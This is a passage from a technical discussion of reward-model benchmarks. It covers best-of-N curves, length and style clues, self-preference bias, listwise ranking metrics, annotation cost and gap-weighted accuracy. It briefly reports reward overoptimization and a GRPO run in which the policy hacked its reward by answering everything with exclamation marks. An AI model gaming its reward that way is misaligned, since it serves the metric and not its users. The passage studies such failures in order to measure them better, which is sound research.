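Both terms are 0 or 1, so the squared difference is 1 exactly when the sample contains a correct response and the reward model picks a wrong one. The error is therefore the average distance between the reward model's curve and that of a model that always picks a correct response when there is one.

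Accuracy on items with one correct response can differ greatly from these numbers. Suppose every prompt has 8 correct responses out of 32, and the reward model ranks one wrong response first, then the 8 correct ones, then the other 23 wrong ones. Its pairwise accuracy is 96%, and it scores 87.5% on best-of-4 items with one correct response. But its best-of-K curve rises from 25% to a maximum of 71% at K = 7, then falls to 50% at K = 16 and to 0 at K = 32. The error is 0.50. Only the end score clearly shows that a developer who reranks 32 samples would get a wrong answer every time.

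The fourth PPE metric is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). Frick and colleagues rescale the scores for each prompt so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1, then treat the rescaled scores as predictions of correctness. Rescaling stops a reward model from raising its AUROC merely by scoring responses to easy prompts higher, but it can also distort the result if responses to different prompts are pooled. For example, an easy prompt might have correct responses at 1, 0.5 and 0.2 and a wrong one at 0, while a hard prompt has a correct response at 1 and wrong ones at 0.6, 0.3 and 0. The reward model ranks every correct response above every wrong one within each prompt, but the pooled AUROC is only 81% because some correct responses to the easy prompt score below wrong responses to the hard one.

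PPE's filter also makes its pools kinder than real ones, because nearly every set of 32 contains several correct responses.

Reward model tests are spreading to other media. *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) covers responses that interleave text and images. *Video Understanding Reward Modeling* (2026) reports best-of-N results on VideoMME, a set of questions about videos, for pools of up to eight answers. Like PPE, it leaves out questions on which all candidates are right or all are wrong. At N = 8, its two reward models only modestly outperform majority voting, which picks the most common answer. Majority voting needs no reward model, so a rising best-of-N curve is weak evidence of a good reward model unless it also exceeds that baseline.

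### Clues that give the answer away

In RewardBench's maths pairs, the human-written solutions average 219 tokens (words or pieces of words), while machine-written solutions to the same problems average 407. The human solutions are shorter because people skip steps and do arithmetic in their heads. A reward model can therefore do well on these pairs by preferring shorter solutions, without checking the maths.

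*AceMath* (2024) reports that accuracy exceeds 95% on RewardBench's maths pairs, which contain this clue, while most reward models get around 30% or less on RewardMATH, which removes it. Some of that fall comes from having nine wrong solutions instead of one. If scores are normally distributed, as in the RMGAP calculation, a pairwise accuracy of 95% implies a best-of-10 accuracy of about 77%, and a best-of-10 accuracy of 30% implies a pairwise accuracy of about 73%. So the format explains less than a third of the fall, and the rest comes from the different solutions.

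RewardMATH may still contain a clue to which solution is correct, since GPT-4 wrote the final version of every correct solution. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, varied the sources of the solutions more systematically. They scored 14 reward models on 16 versions of a maths test and computed the squared correlation, $r^2$, between the test scores and how badly each model overoptimized under best-of-N. They measured overoptimization as the area between the curves of the reward model's reward and the true reward, divided by the area under the true reward curve.

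Even with one chosen and one rejected solution per problem throughout, $r^2$ depended heavily on who wrote the solutions. For one of the two policies tested, pairing correct human solutions with wrong ones from a GPT-4 without RLHF gave an $r^2$ of 0.03. Having GPT-4o rewrite the human solutions raised it to 0.18, and keeping the human solutions but taking the wrong ones from randomly chosen models raised it to 0.25. Making both changes raised it to 0.82. The test covered only fourteen reward models and only maths problems, but the difference is too large to dismiss.

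Natural samples can contain style clues too. PPE's results include a baseline, NaiveVerbosityModel, which evidently just prefers longer responses. It scores 31% on the coding pairs, so a rule that always picked the shorter response would score about 69%, higher than all but one of the fifteen reward models and judges in the same table.

### Natural errors, and whose errors they are

Some test builders ask a model to make mistakes because natural mistakes of the right kind are hard to collect. Frick and colleagues object that these deliberate errors don't resemble the ones a reward model has to score in training. Malik and colleagues compared the two kinds while building the factuality domain of RewardBench 2. They found that responses with natural errors were harder for reward models than responses from models instructed to insert subtle errors. Natural errors alone would have left too few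 prompts, so they used both kinds, with instructed errors in slightly more than half the items.

A test with pairs can be much harder than one with four candidates. PPE's pairs contain only natural errors, and both responses come from the same model. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B picks the better response in 56% of them, barely above the 50% expected by chance, but scores 75.8% on RewardBench 2, where a random scorer would get about 25%. The two sets also cover different subjects, so they differ in more than their errors.

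Mixing models across the whole test seems to matter more than mixing them within each item. For the factuality domain, Malik and colleagues compared items whose four responses all came from one model with items that mixed models. They found no clear difference in difficulty, and scores on the different versions correlated at more than 0.85. Even their single-model items used different models from one item to the next. Kim and colleagues (2025) instead took every wrong solution in a test from the same model, and got an $r^2$ of 0.68 with Qwen1.5-7B and 0.50 with Gemma2-27B, compared with 0.82 when the wrong solutions came from random models.

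For precise instruction following, taking all four responses to an item from the same model is an advantage. If a weak model obeyed an instruction and a strong model ignored it, people could disagree about which response was better. Responses from the same model are similar in general quality, so which one is better depends on whether it follows the instruction.

The source of the candidates also matters because reward models rank responses from the language model they are built on slightly higher. Malik and colleagues had reward models based on Llama, Qwen and Tulu (the Allen Institute's open models) score responses from eight language models to 977 prompts. Scores from different reward models are not comparable, so the team converted them to ranks within each prompt. Each group of reward models ranked responses from its own base model or family higher than the other groups did. The quality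 of the responses cannot explain this, because every group ranked the same ones. The bias also appeared among reward models with the same training data, although training on preference data that included Tulu's responses strengthened the bias towards Tulu.

If one model family writes a large share of the correct responses in a test, reward models built on that family have an advantage. RewardBench 2 reduces this advantage by using responses from 20 models. PPE largely avoids it, because a preference for one model's writing should raise the scores of all 32 responses to a prompt by a similar amount.

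### Testing generative judges on lists

RewardBench 2 allows a generative judge either to see the prompt with all four responses and pick the best, or to rate each response separately from 1 to 10. In the second method, the test treats the ratings as rewards, and a correct response that shares the top rating earns partial credit of 0.5 in a two-way tie, 0.33 in a three-way tie and 0.25 in a four-way tie. Malik and colleagues report whichever method gives the judge the higher score, which gives judges a small advantage over scalar reward models, which are scored only once.

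In Stanford's AIMS database, ties make up about 2% of all results on Malik and colleagues' benchmark, so the tie rule has little effect on most scores. The rule matters a great deal on RewardMATH, where a tie counts as a failure. Kim and colleagues (2024) found that most language models outside the GPT-4 family scored close to zero as judges because they gave every solution the same rating. The GPT-4 family may also have scored higher partly because the style was familiar, as GPT-4 had rewritten all the correct solutions.

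RMB's best-of-k test is stricter for judges than for scalar reward models. A judge compares the winner with each loser separately and has to choose the winner every time. With three losers, a judge that guesses passes 12.5% of the time, compared with 25% for a scalar reward model with random scores. On RMB's harmlessness items, the judge Llama2-70b-chat got 60.2% of pairs right but passed only 24.9% of lists, while the scalar model Tulu-v2.5-13b-preference-mix-rm got 54.5% of pairs right and passed 35.1% of lists.

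Zhou and colleagues report that scores fall by an average of 17.5 points from pairs to lists, and by more for judges than for scalar models. Part of that extra fall would occur even if the judges were as capable as the scalar models. They also report that critic models, a type of judge, do comparatively well on lists. But the two Skywork critics in their results have the same harmlessness score in both formats (0.614 for one and 0.578 for the other), which may well be an error in the table.

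A judge's score also depends on whether it could have answered the prompt itself. *Confidence as a Reward* (2025) found a correlation of 0.83 between eight Llama and Qwen models' results on MATH problems and their scores on RewardMATH. On RMB, which has more varied prompts, Zhou and colleagues found a correlation of 0.64 between how well language models judge and their place on a public chatbot leaderboard.

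### Lower scores and better predictions

Reward models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench. The change of format alone would produce roughly this drop, unlike the one on RewardMATH. Nine of Malik and colleagues' stronger reward models, all built on versions of Tulu 3 8B, average 79.9% on RewardBench and 60.6% on RewardBench 2. The calculation that assumes normally distributed scores predicts 61% for a best-of-4 test whose pairs are no harder. The close match is partly luck, because the domains differ and the Ties domain has its own scoring rule. For five others, which use a Llama base or only Skywork's training data, the average fell from 88.4% to 69.4%, about 6 points more than the calculation predicts.

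The best models already have little room to improve on some parts of RewardBench 2. In Malik and colleagues' published results, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a scalar model with 8 billion parameters, leads with 84.1%. LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b, a generative judge, follows at 82.1%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro gets 79.5%. The leader scores 98.4% on Focus and 96.7% on safety, so those domains can hardly separate the best models any more. It scores only 66.3% on precise instruction following. Stanford's database lists Lambert and colleagues' original RewardBench as saturated and RewardBench 2 as not saturated. The general-purpose judges near the top, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, date from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better.

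A harder test may rank reward models in almost the same order as an easier one. Across 17 of the reward models that Malik and colleagues trained, scores on RewardBench and RewardBench 2 have a Pearson correlation of 0.97. The correlation is still about 0.90 among the nine Tulu-based models alone, so the inclusion of very weak models doesn't explain it. RewardMATH, by contrast, changed the order. Oasst-rm-2.1-pythia-1.4b, one of the top models on RewardBench, scored lower on RewardMATH than the model that came last on RewardBench.

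A test can also be hard because it is flawed. Flipping a random fifth of the labels in a pairwise test would lower a reward model's accuracy from 90% to 74%, and a weaker one's from 80% to 68%. The test would be harder, but the gap between the two models would shrink from 10 points to 6. This error rate is realistic, as Kim and colleagues (2024) cite findings that about 20% of the annotations in the dataset behind RewardBench's maths pairs are wrong.

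Adding candidates doesn't guarantee that a test set will predict overoptimization better. When Kim and colleagues (2025) compared one correct solution with three restyled versions of a single wrong one, the $r^2$ between test results and overoptimization was 0.21. It was 0.82 for single pairs with wrong solutions from random models, and 0.92 with three wrong solutions from different models. Restyling adds comparisons but no new mistakes, so a reward model that misses the error in one version will probably miss it in the others.

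## Ranking a whole list of responses

A best-of-k test checks only whether the best response comes first. Listwise metrics also score the order of the other responses, so they need a gold ranking of all or most of the list, which is expensive to collect. The best-known listwise metric, Kendall's tau, is pairwise accuracy on a different scale.

### Two reward models, one mistake each

For a prompt with $n$ responses, let $g_i$ be the place of response $i$ in the gold ranking and $s_i$ its place in the reward model's ranking, where 1 is the best. Evaluators compute a listwise metric separately for each prompt and then average the results, because scores for different prompts aren't comparable.

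Kendall's tau counts pairs. If the reward model orders $C$ pairs correctly and $D$ pairs incorrectly, then

$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

Spearman's rho, applied here to the responses to one prompt, measures how far each response is from its correct place:

$$\rho_S = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i (g_i-s_i)^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

Normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) comes from the evaluation of search engines, where the first results matter most. Each response has a gain, here $n-g_i$, which shrinks the further down the reward model places it. Dividing by the total for a perfect ranking gives a maximum of 1:

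$$\text{NDCG} = \frac{\sum_i (n-g_i)/\log_2(1+s_i)}{\sum_i (n-g_i)/\log_2(1+g_i)}.$$

Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average over prompts of $1/s_{\text{best}}$, where $s_{\text{best}}$ is the rank the reward model gives the best response. Exact match is the share of prompts on which the reward model orders every pair correctly.

Chatterjee's xi, a coefficient from 2020, measures how smoothly one ranking follows the other. List the responses from best to worst by gold reward, and let $s_{(1)},\dots,s_{(n)}$ be their places in the reward model's ranking. Then

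$$\xi = 1 - \frac{3\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}|s_{(i+1)}-s_{(i)}|}{n^2-1}.$$

Suppose five responses have the gold order A, B, C, D, E. One reward model ranks them B, A, C, D, E, swapping the best two. Another ranks them A, B, C, E, D, swapping the worst two.

| Metric | Best two swapped | Worst two swapped | Perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy, all 10 pairs | 90% | 90% | 100% |
| Kendall's tau | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1 |
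| Spearman's rho | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1 |
| Chatterjee's xi | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| Exact match | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| NDCG | 0.950 | 0.994 | 1 |
| Reciprocal rank | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Best-of-5 accuracy | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Only the last three metrics distinguish the two models. A developer who reranks five responses uses only the top one, so the first model's mistake gives them the second-best response, while the second model's mistake has no effect. In GRPO both mistakes matter, because every score affects the update.

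NDCG gives more weight to the top of the list, but not always enough for reranking. Suppose five responses, from A (best) to E (worst), have linear gains of 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. A reward model that ranks them A, E, D, C, B picks the best response but has an NDCG of 0.891, lower than the 0.950 of a model that ranks them B, A, C, D, E and picks the second best. A common variant with exponential gains of 15, 7, 3, 1 and 0 scores the first model higher, at 0.913 against 0.862. NDCG can also be high for poor rankings. With the linear gains, a random ranking of the five responses averages 0.81 and a completely reversed one gets 0.61.

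MRR has two versions. The usual one takes the reciprocal of the rank that the reward model gives to the best response. Wen and colleagues instead take the response that the reward model ranks first and use the reciprocal of its rank in the gold ordering. If a reward model puts the worst of five responses first and the other four in the right order, the usual version gives 0.5, because the best response is second. Wen and colleagues' version gives 0.2, which better reflects that reranking would return the worst response.

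A completely reversed ranking gets the same xi of 0.5 as a perfect one, because xi measures whether one ranking follows from the other, regardless of direction. A swap in the middle of the list also lowers xi more (to 0.25) than a swap at either end (to 0.375). Despite these oddities, xi predicted regret slightly better than most other metrics in Wen and colleagues' experiment, where none of the reward models came close to reversing the gold order.

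All of these metrics use only ranks. If gold scores are available, an evaluator can measure directly how much a developer gains from the reward model's pick. Wen and colleagues' best-of-5 metric divides the pick's gold reward above the list's average by the highest possible gain:

$$\text{Bo5} = \frac{g^*(\text{pick}) - \text{mean}(g^*)}{\max(g^*) - \text{mean}(g^*)},$$

where $g^*$ is the gold reward. If the five gold rewards are 10, 9.9, 5, 2 and 1, picking the second-best response achieves 98% of the possible gain. If they are 10, 6, 5, 2 and 1, it achieves only 23%. Rank metrics treat the two cases as the same mistake.

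### Why tau adds nothing to pairwise accuracy

Without ties, every pair is ordered either correctly or incorrectly, so $C + D = n(n-1)/2$. Pairwise accuracy over the whole list is $C$ divided by that number, and therefore

$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{C+D} = \frac{2C}{C+D} - 1 = 2 \times \text{pairwise accuracy} - 1.$$

Tau is thus pairwise accuracy rescaled so that chance performance is 0. If all lists have the same length, average tau and overall pairwise accuracy rank reward models in the same order and have the same correlation with any other result, apart from sign conventions. If the lists differ in length, the two can differ slightly, because pooling the pairs gives longer lists more weight.

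The formula holds only for accuracy over all pairs in the list. A best-of-4 item with one correct response gives three pairs, each comparing the correct response with an incorrect one, while a full ranking of four gives six. If a benchmark switches from accuracy on those three pairs to tau over all six, any new information comes from the three added pairs rather than from the change of metric.

Spearman's rho is also a rescaled pairwise accuracy, but it weights each pair by the difference between its two gold ranks. In a list of five, the ten pairs have a total weight of 20. Swapping two neighbours misorders one pair with a weight of 1, so weighted accuracy is 95% and rho is 2 × 0.95 − 1 = 0.90. The pair containing the best and worst responses has a weight of 4. Rho therefore contains some information that tau doesn't, although a difference in rank is only a rough substitute for a gap in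 quality. Like tau, rho gives errors at the top of the list no more weight than the same errors at the bottom.

Converting tau to pairwise accuracy makes reported values easier to interpret. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) tests how well 22 judges and reward models rank responses by instruction-following. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the leader in Malik and colleagues' published RewardBench 2 results, has an average tau of only 0.133. Without ties, that would be a pairwise accuracy of about 57%, and InternLM2-20B-Reward's tau of 0.040 would be 52%.

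With ties, the exact relationship breaks down. *IF-RewardBench* uses tau-b, which removes tied pairs from the denominator:

$$\tau_b = \frac{C-D}{\sqrt{(P-T_r)(P-T_g)}},$$

where $P$ is the number of pairs, $T_r$ the number tied in the reward model's ranking and $T_g$ the number tied in the gold ranking. If pairwise accuracy counts a reward model's ties as mistakes, tau-b will be higher than the formula for untied rankings predicts.

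### Three metrics on the same videos

*You Only Judge Once* reports best-of-N accuracy, pairwise accuracy and tau for fifteen models on 495 video questions, each with four ranked responses. Some models score each response directly, while the generative judges compare all six pairs, and each response's score is the number of comparisons it wins.

| Model | Source of scores | Best-of-4 | Pairwise | 2 × pairwise − 1 | Reported tau |
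|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Reward | Win counts | 44.8% | 68.4% | 0.368 | 0.496 |
| LLaVA-Critic | Win counts | 40.2% | 69.0% | 0.380 | 0.421 |
| MM-RLHF-Reward | Direct | 36.6% | 67.0% | 0.340 | 0.352 |
| IXC-2.5-Reward | Direct | 48.7% | 74.0% | 0.480 | 0.491 |
| Skywork-VL-Reward | Direct | 46.7% | 74.4% | 0.488 | 0.499 |
| Molmo2-4B multi-response model | Direct | 50.7% | 77.4% | 0.548 | 0.550 |

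R1-Reward and MM-RLHF-Reward have similar pairwise scores but differ by 8 points on best-of-4. This gap is weaker evidence that pairwise accuracy misses something than it appears, because R1-Reward's tau is far higher than its pairwise accuracy implies. For the five models that score responses directly, tau is within 0.012 of the value predicted from pairwise accuracy. For the ten judges with win counts, it is at least 0.019 higher than predicted, and for R1-Reward the difference is 0.128.

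The likely cause is ties, which arise when a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, leaving some responses with the same number of wins. The paper gives no rule for handling them. If pairwise accuracy counts ties as mistakes and the reported tau is tau-b, R1-Reward's two figures would be consistent if about 10% of its pairs were tied, which would require cyclic preferences on roughly 20 to 30% of the lists. Giving half credit for ties would raise its pairwise accuracy to about 73.5%, close to that of other models with a similar best-of-4 score. Alternatively, pairwise accuracy may come from the judge's individual verdicts and tau from the win counts, which would average out some of the errors. Either way, much of the apparent disagreement between the formats probably comes from how the evaluation scores a judge.

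The smaller reversal between Skywork-VL-Reward and IXC-2.5-Reward is also weak evidence, because their best-of-4 scores differ by 2 points and each has a standard error of about 2.2. Across all fifteen models, best-of-4 accuracy has a Pearson correlation of 0.88 with pairwise accuracy and 0.89 with tau. Without R1-Reward, the correlation with pairwise accuracy rises to 0.94.

A judge may also perform differently when it reads the whole list at once. R1-Reward picked the best response on 44.9% of the video questions when the team counted its pairwise wins, but on only 36.0% when it judged all four responses together. On a similar test with images, its score fell from 58.8% to 40.0%. GPT-5 did equally well with both methods, and Qwen3-VL-32B scored 6.7 points higher on images when it judged the whole list.

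### Training a reward model on whole lists

The main contribution of *You Only Judge Once* is a reward model that reads all the responses to a prompt in a single sequence and gives each a score. Training raises the probability of the best response among the $N$ candidates:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\frac{e^{r_{\text{best}}}}{\sum_{i=1}^{N}e^{r_i}}.$$

For two responses, this is the Bradley-Terry loss. The model processes each response together with those before it, so a response's score can depend on the other candidates and their order. Testing such a model on isolated pairs therefore may not show how it will rank a group of four, which is a better reason for listwise testing than any property of tau.

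The team also tried a loss that models the complete ranking. It averaged 63.8% across six benchmarks, compared with 64.8% for the loss that only identifies the best response. The difference is small, and the full-ranking loss did better on two of the six. These results show little sign that training on the order of the lower responses helps.

The team then used GRPO to train Molmo2-4B, a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model, on 50,000 prompts with four responses each, using the multi-response reward model. Its win rate on WildVision, a set of open-ended image questions, rose from 54.6% to 60.2%. Training with a conventional reward model, which scores each response separately, raised it to only 55.8%. On LLaVA-Bench, the model scored 92.4 before training, 97.0 after training with the multi-response reward model and 91.6 after training with the conventional one.

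The two runs used different training settings, however. The multi-response run updated all the weights of the policy's language model, with a learning rate of 0.00001 and a KL coefficient of 0.05. The conventional run, the most stable of four attempts, updated only a small set of added weights, with half the learning rate and a KL coefficient of 0.02. None of the four attempts used the multi-response run's settings. Two of them ended in severe reward hacking, and in one of these the policy answered everything with exclamation marks. It's unclear how much of this instability came from the reward model.

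The comparison also can't show that listwise metrics predict reinforcement learning results better than pairwise ones, because the multi-response design would have scored higher in either format. In a smaller experiment with the same base model, the conventional design did worse on all six benchmarks, including the four that use only pairs.

### Exact match in CheemsBench

*CHEEMS* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) combines pairwise accuracy with exact match. Its test set, CheemsBench, has 1,146 Chinese prompts from public datasets and 1,346 instructions from real users, each with five responses from various models. The overall score averages accuracy and exact match across the two groups of prompts.

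Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, the best existing reward model tested, got 75.4% of pairs right on the public prompts but had an exact match rate of 32.9%. The team's own model, trained on a matching Chinese preference dataset, reached 85.7% and 50.8%. The gold rankings contain ties, and tied pairs aren't scored, so each public prompt has about 6.8 scored pairs on average. If errors were independent, 75.4% accuracy would imply an exact match rate of about 15%. The higher actual rate means errors cluster on certain prompts, as they do in best-of-k tests.

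Exact match therefore measures something pairwise accuracy doesn't. Doubao-pro-128k, for example, was 2.5 points more accurate than Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the user instructions, but their exact match rates were nearly the same, at 16.4% and 16.3%. This extra information is of little use for reranking, because a swap of the worst two responses counts as much as a complete reversal. Wrong labels also distort exact match even more than best-of-k accuracy, because each item depends on more labels. If 5% of labels are wrong at random, about 30% of lists with seven scored pairs contain an error.

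### What a ranked list costs

If people rank a list by comparing every pair, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the list's length. Sorting takes far fewer because it skips comparisons whose results can be inferred from others. For example, if A beats B and B beats C, nobody needs to compare A with C. A best-of-k label takes even fewer comparisons, because finding the best of $k$ responses takes only $k-1$, each between the current favourite and the next candidate.

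| Label | 5 responses | 32 responses |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 10 comparisons | 496 comparisons |
| Full ranking by merge sort | at most 8 comparisons | at most 129 comparisons |
| Best response only | 4 comparisons | 31 comparisons |
| Absolute ratings | 5 ratings | 32 ratings |

Sorting saves effort by skipping redundant comparisons that would expose mistakes. If an annotator wrongly prefers B to A, the algorithm may use that answer to place several other responses and never include a comparison that could reveal the error. With absolute ratings, the number of judgments grows only linearly with the number of responses, but many responses tie. CheemsBench's annotators therefore rate the responses first and then compare only those with the same rating.

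Longer lists also make each comparison harder. In their study of regret, Wen and colleagues simulated annotators with the Bradley-Terry model, setting the log odds of a correct answer to twice the gap in gold reward. Such an annotator is right 88% of the time when the gap is 1, but only 55% of the time when it is 0.1. If gold rewards are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, two random responses are 1.13 apart on average, and the annotator is right about 91% of the time at that gap. Neighbours in a ranking are closer together. Their average gap is 0.58 for five responses and 0.13 for 32, at which the annotator is right about 76% and 57% of the time. The last comparisons needed to complete a long ranking are therefore only slightly more reliable than chance, and most of them involve responses that a reranker would never pick.

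Partial rankings can leave near-equal responses unordered. For each CheemsBench prompt, annotators make five comparisons of three neighbouring responses. Five responses yield five such groups only if the list wraps around, so every pair appears at least once and half appear twice. An algorithm then draws an arrow from each preferred response to the one it beat. Wherever the arrows form a cycle, it treats the responses as tied, and it repeats this until no cycles remain. This leaves 32% of the pairs on public prompts and 27% on user instructions unordered. About 20% of the human judgements on public prompts and 22% on user instructions conflicted with the final rankings, compared with 26% and 32% of GPT-4o's.

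These labels take a lot of work. A CheemsBench annotator completes about 40 three-way comparisons in a working day, or one every 12 minutes, including time to check facts. The 2,492 prompts need 12,460 comparisons, which would take one person about 310 working days. Two people annotate each prompt independently, which doubles that time, and several rounds of review add more.

For the video rankings in *You Only Judge Once*, 1,116 crowdworkers made about 94,000 pairwise judgements of responses from 19 models, or only about one vote for each pair of responses to a question. The team combined the votes into 57,998 preferences, discarded 22% of them to remove cycles, and sorted the rest into a ranking. The order of some close responses may therefore be largely arbitrary. No model in the paper picks the top-ranked response on more than 52.5% of these questions, and noisy labels may be part of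 the reason.

### Ranking language models instead of responses

PPE's human preference data consists of 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous language models. Together, these pairwise votes rank the 20 models that wrote the responses. To get a second ranking of the same models, Frick and colleagues have a reward model score both responses in every comparison and count the higher score as its vote.

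Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau then measure how closely the reward model's ranking of language models matches the human ranking. Row-wise Pearson correlation uses more detail by comparing each language model's win rates against the other 19, as judged by the reward model, with the same win rates as judged by people. A reward model can therefore score lower for misjudging the size of an advantage, even if it ranks the models correctly.

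*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) introduced the confidence metrics for comparing benchmarks. The evaluator repeatedly resamples the comparisons to see how stable the results are. *Separability* is the share of model pairs for which the resampled results consistently favour the same model, whether or not that model is the right one. *Confidence agreement* gives a pair 1 if the reward model and the human votes confidently favour the same model, −1 if they confidently favour different ones, and 0 if either doesn't confidently favour one model. A Brier score also penalizes confident but wrong predictions.

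Athene-RM-70B has a separability of 84.7% and a confidence agreement of 93.9%. If the agreement were an average over all 190 pairs of models, it couldn't be higher than the separability, so Frick and colleagues probably averaged only over pairs separated by the human votes.

Averaging over many votes hides a reward model's mistakes on individual responses. Athene-RM-70B agrees with the human vote in only 66.6% of comparisons, but its tau of 0.821 means it orders 91% of the pairs of language models correctly. A reward model could get a perfect ranking by recognizing which language model wrote each response and always favouring the stronger one. That ability would be useless for reranking or reinforcement learning, where all the responses to a prompt usually come from the same policy. This may be why Frick and colleagues found almost no correlation between these tau and rho values and how much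 people liked the policies after DPO training, whereas plain pairwise accuracy on the same votes was the best predictor.

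## Weighting errors by the size of the quality gap

Pairwise accuracy and Kendall's tau count every misordered pair equally, whether the two responses are nearly equal or one is far worse. *Gap-weighted accuracy* weights each pair by its *gold gap*, the difference in gold reward between its two responses. When a developer uses the reward model to choose between two responses, this score gives the exact gain in gold reward over a random pick, which plain accuracy can't do. But it needs a numerical measure of quality, and such measures are often noisy where the weights are largest.

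### What "margin" can mean

Papers on reward models use the word "margin" both for the gold gap and for the *reward margin*, the difference between the reward model's own scores. An evaluator can weight every test pair by its gold gap, or discard the pairs with small gold gaps and compute ordinary accuracy on the rest. Both methods check only whether the reward model puts the responses in the right order. The reward margin measures how strongly the reward model prefers one response, which may have little to do with how much better that response is.

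Developers also build margins into training. They subtract a number $m$ from the score difference in the usual loss:

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-) - m\big).$$

With $m = 1$, a pair that the reward model orders correctly by 1 point has a loss of 0.69 instead of 0.31, so training keeps pushing the two scores apart. This changes how a reward model learns, but it isn't a way to evaluate one.

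### The gain from picking the better of two

Let $\Delta_i$ be the gold gap of test pair $i$. Gap-weighted accuracy is the share of the total gap that lies in correctly ordered pairs:

$$A_{\text{gap}} = \frac{\sum_i \Delta_i\,\mathbb{1}\big[r(x_i,y_i^+) > r(x_i,y_i^-)\big]}{\sum_i \Delta_i}.$$

Suppose a policy writes two responses to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the higher score. A random pick would get, on average, the midpoint of the two gold rewards. A correct pick is half the gap above this midpoint and a wrong pick is half the gap below it. Averaging over pairs gives

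$$\text{expected gain} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{\Delta}{2}\big(2\cdot\mathbb{1}[\text{correct}] - 1\big)\Big] = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\Delta]}{2}\,\big(2A_{\text{gap}} - 1\big).$$

The mean gap depends only on the prompts, the policy and the gold reward. Reward models tested on the same pairs therefore rank in the same order by gap-weighted accuracy as by best-of-2 reranking. A score of 50% is no better than chance. The regret relative to a perfect picker is $\mathbb{E}[\Delta](1-A_{\text{gap}})$.

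If eight of ten response pairs have a quality gap of 0.1 and two have a gap of 2.0, the mean gap is 0.48. Always picking the better response therefore gains an average of 0.24 per pair over picking at random. A reward model that misorders only two of the small-gap pairs has the same 80% pairwise accuracy as one that misorders only the two large-gap pairs.

| Reward model's errors | Plain accuracy | Gap-weighted accuracy | Accuracy on the large-gap pairs | Gain over a random pick |
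|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two small-gap pairs | 80% | 96% | 100% | +0.22 |
| Both large-gap pairs | 80% | 17% | 0% | −0.16 |

Plain accuracy can't tell the two models apart, even though reranking with the second is worse than picking at random.

The formula applies to pairs that come from the developer's own policy. Razin and colleagues warn that plain accuracy can mislead when the benchmark's prompts and responses differ substantially from those in training, and the same is true of weighted accuracy. If the gold reward only marks responses as right or wrong, weighting changes nothing within a prompt, because every pair of a correct and a wrong response has the same gap and all other pairs have a gap of 0. Gap weighting therefore matters mainly for open-ended tasks, where responses differ by degrees.

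With more than two candidates, the exact link no longer holds, because gap-weighted accuracy over a whole list depends on the position of every response, while best-of-N uses only the top one. The flawed reward model from the earlier example, which gives its highest scores to a bad 1% of responses, has a gap-weighted accuracy of about 99%. It achieves only 37% of a perfect picker's gain at N = 100, so testing on large pools is still necessary when errors are weighted by gap.

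If the reward model's score is gold reward plus normal noise, its gain is a fraction $\rho$ of the perfect picker's at any N, so $A_{\text{gap}} = (1+\rho)/2$. A plain accuracy of 70% then implies a gap-weighted accuracy of 79%, and 80% implies 90%. Compared with this baseline, a reward model with 80% plain accuracy but 75% gap-weighted accuracy would be making far more large errors than normal noise explains.

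### Are large-gap pairs too easy to be useful?

One objection is that any decent reward model can distinguish an excellent response from a terrible one, so pairs with large gaps would inflate every model's score without helping to distinguish the good ones. Zhou and colleagues shared this concern when they built RMB. To make the benchmark difficult, they kept only pairs whose GPT-4 ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, differed by less than 2.5 points.

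The normal noise model shows where the objection is right. If gold reward has a standard deviation of 1, reward models whose noise has a standard deviation of 1 and 0.5 have overall accuracies of 75% and 85%, respectively.

| Gold gap | Noisier model's accuracy | Better model's accuracy | Difference | Difference × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.8% | 55.6% | 2.8 points | 0.003 |
| 0.5 | 63.8% | 76.0% | 12.2 points | 0.06 |
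| 1 | 76.0% | 92.1% | 16.1 points | 0.16 |
| 2 | 92.1% | 99.8% | 7.6 points | 0.15 |
| 3 | 98.3% | about 100% | 1.7 points | 0.05 |

A test that used only gaps of 3 or more would hardly separate the two models. But gap-weighted accuracy also includes the middle of the range, where the models differ most and a mistake already means a substantial loss of quality. The last column gives the difference in regret per pair, which is largest for gaps of about 1 to 2. The objection therefore applies much more to discarding small-gap pairs than to weighting all pairs by their gap.

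The noise model also assumes that large errors are extremely rare, which is the assumption a test should check. A reward model that occasionally prefers a fluent but dangerous answer may lose little accuracy, but each such mistake is serious. If it makes this mistake on 1% of large-gap pairs, a test with 100 of them will miss the problem 37% of the time, and an evaluator who removes large-gap pairs will always miss it.

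Published results by gap size are scarce, and they don't always show accuracy rising with the gap. *Elo-Evolve* (2026) reports how often pairwise comparisons by a language model identified the better response. Accuracy was 55.1% at a gap of 1, 63.5% at 2, 64.4% at 3 and 56.2% at 4. The noise levels estimated for the three smaller gaps would imply an accuracy of about 69 to 75% at a gap of 4.

Part of this drop may be due to chance. Only 53 pairs had a gap of 4, with three comparisons each, so the standard error is between 4 and 7 points, depending on how strongly the repeated comparisons agree. Errors in the quality labels could also contribute. Still, gap-weighted accuracy over the pairs with gaps of 2 to 4 is 62.3%, slightly below the plain accuracy of 62.8%, whereas random noise alone would have put it above the plain accuracy.

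### Where gold gaps come from

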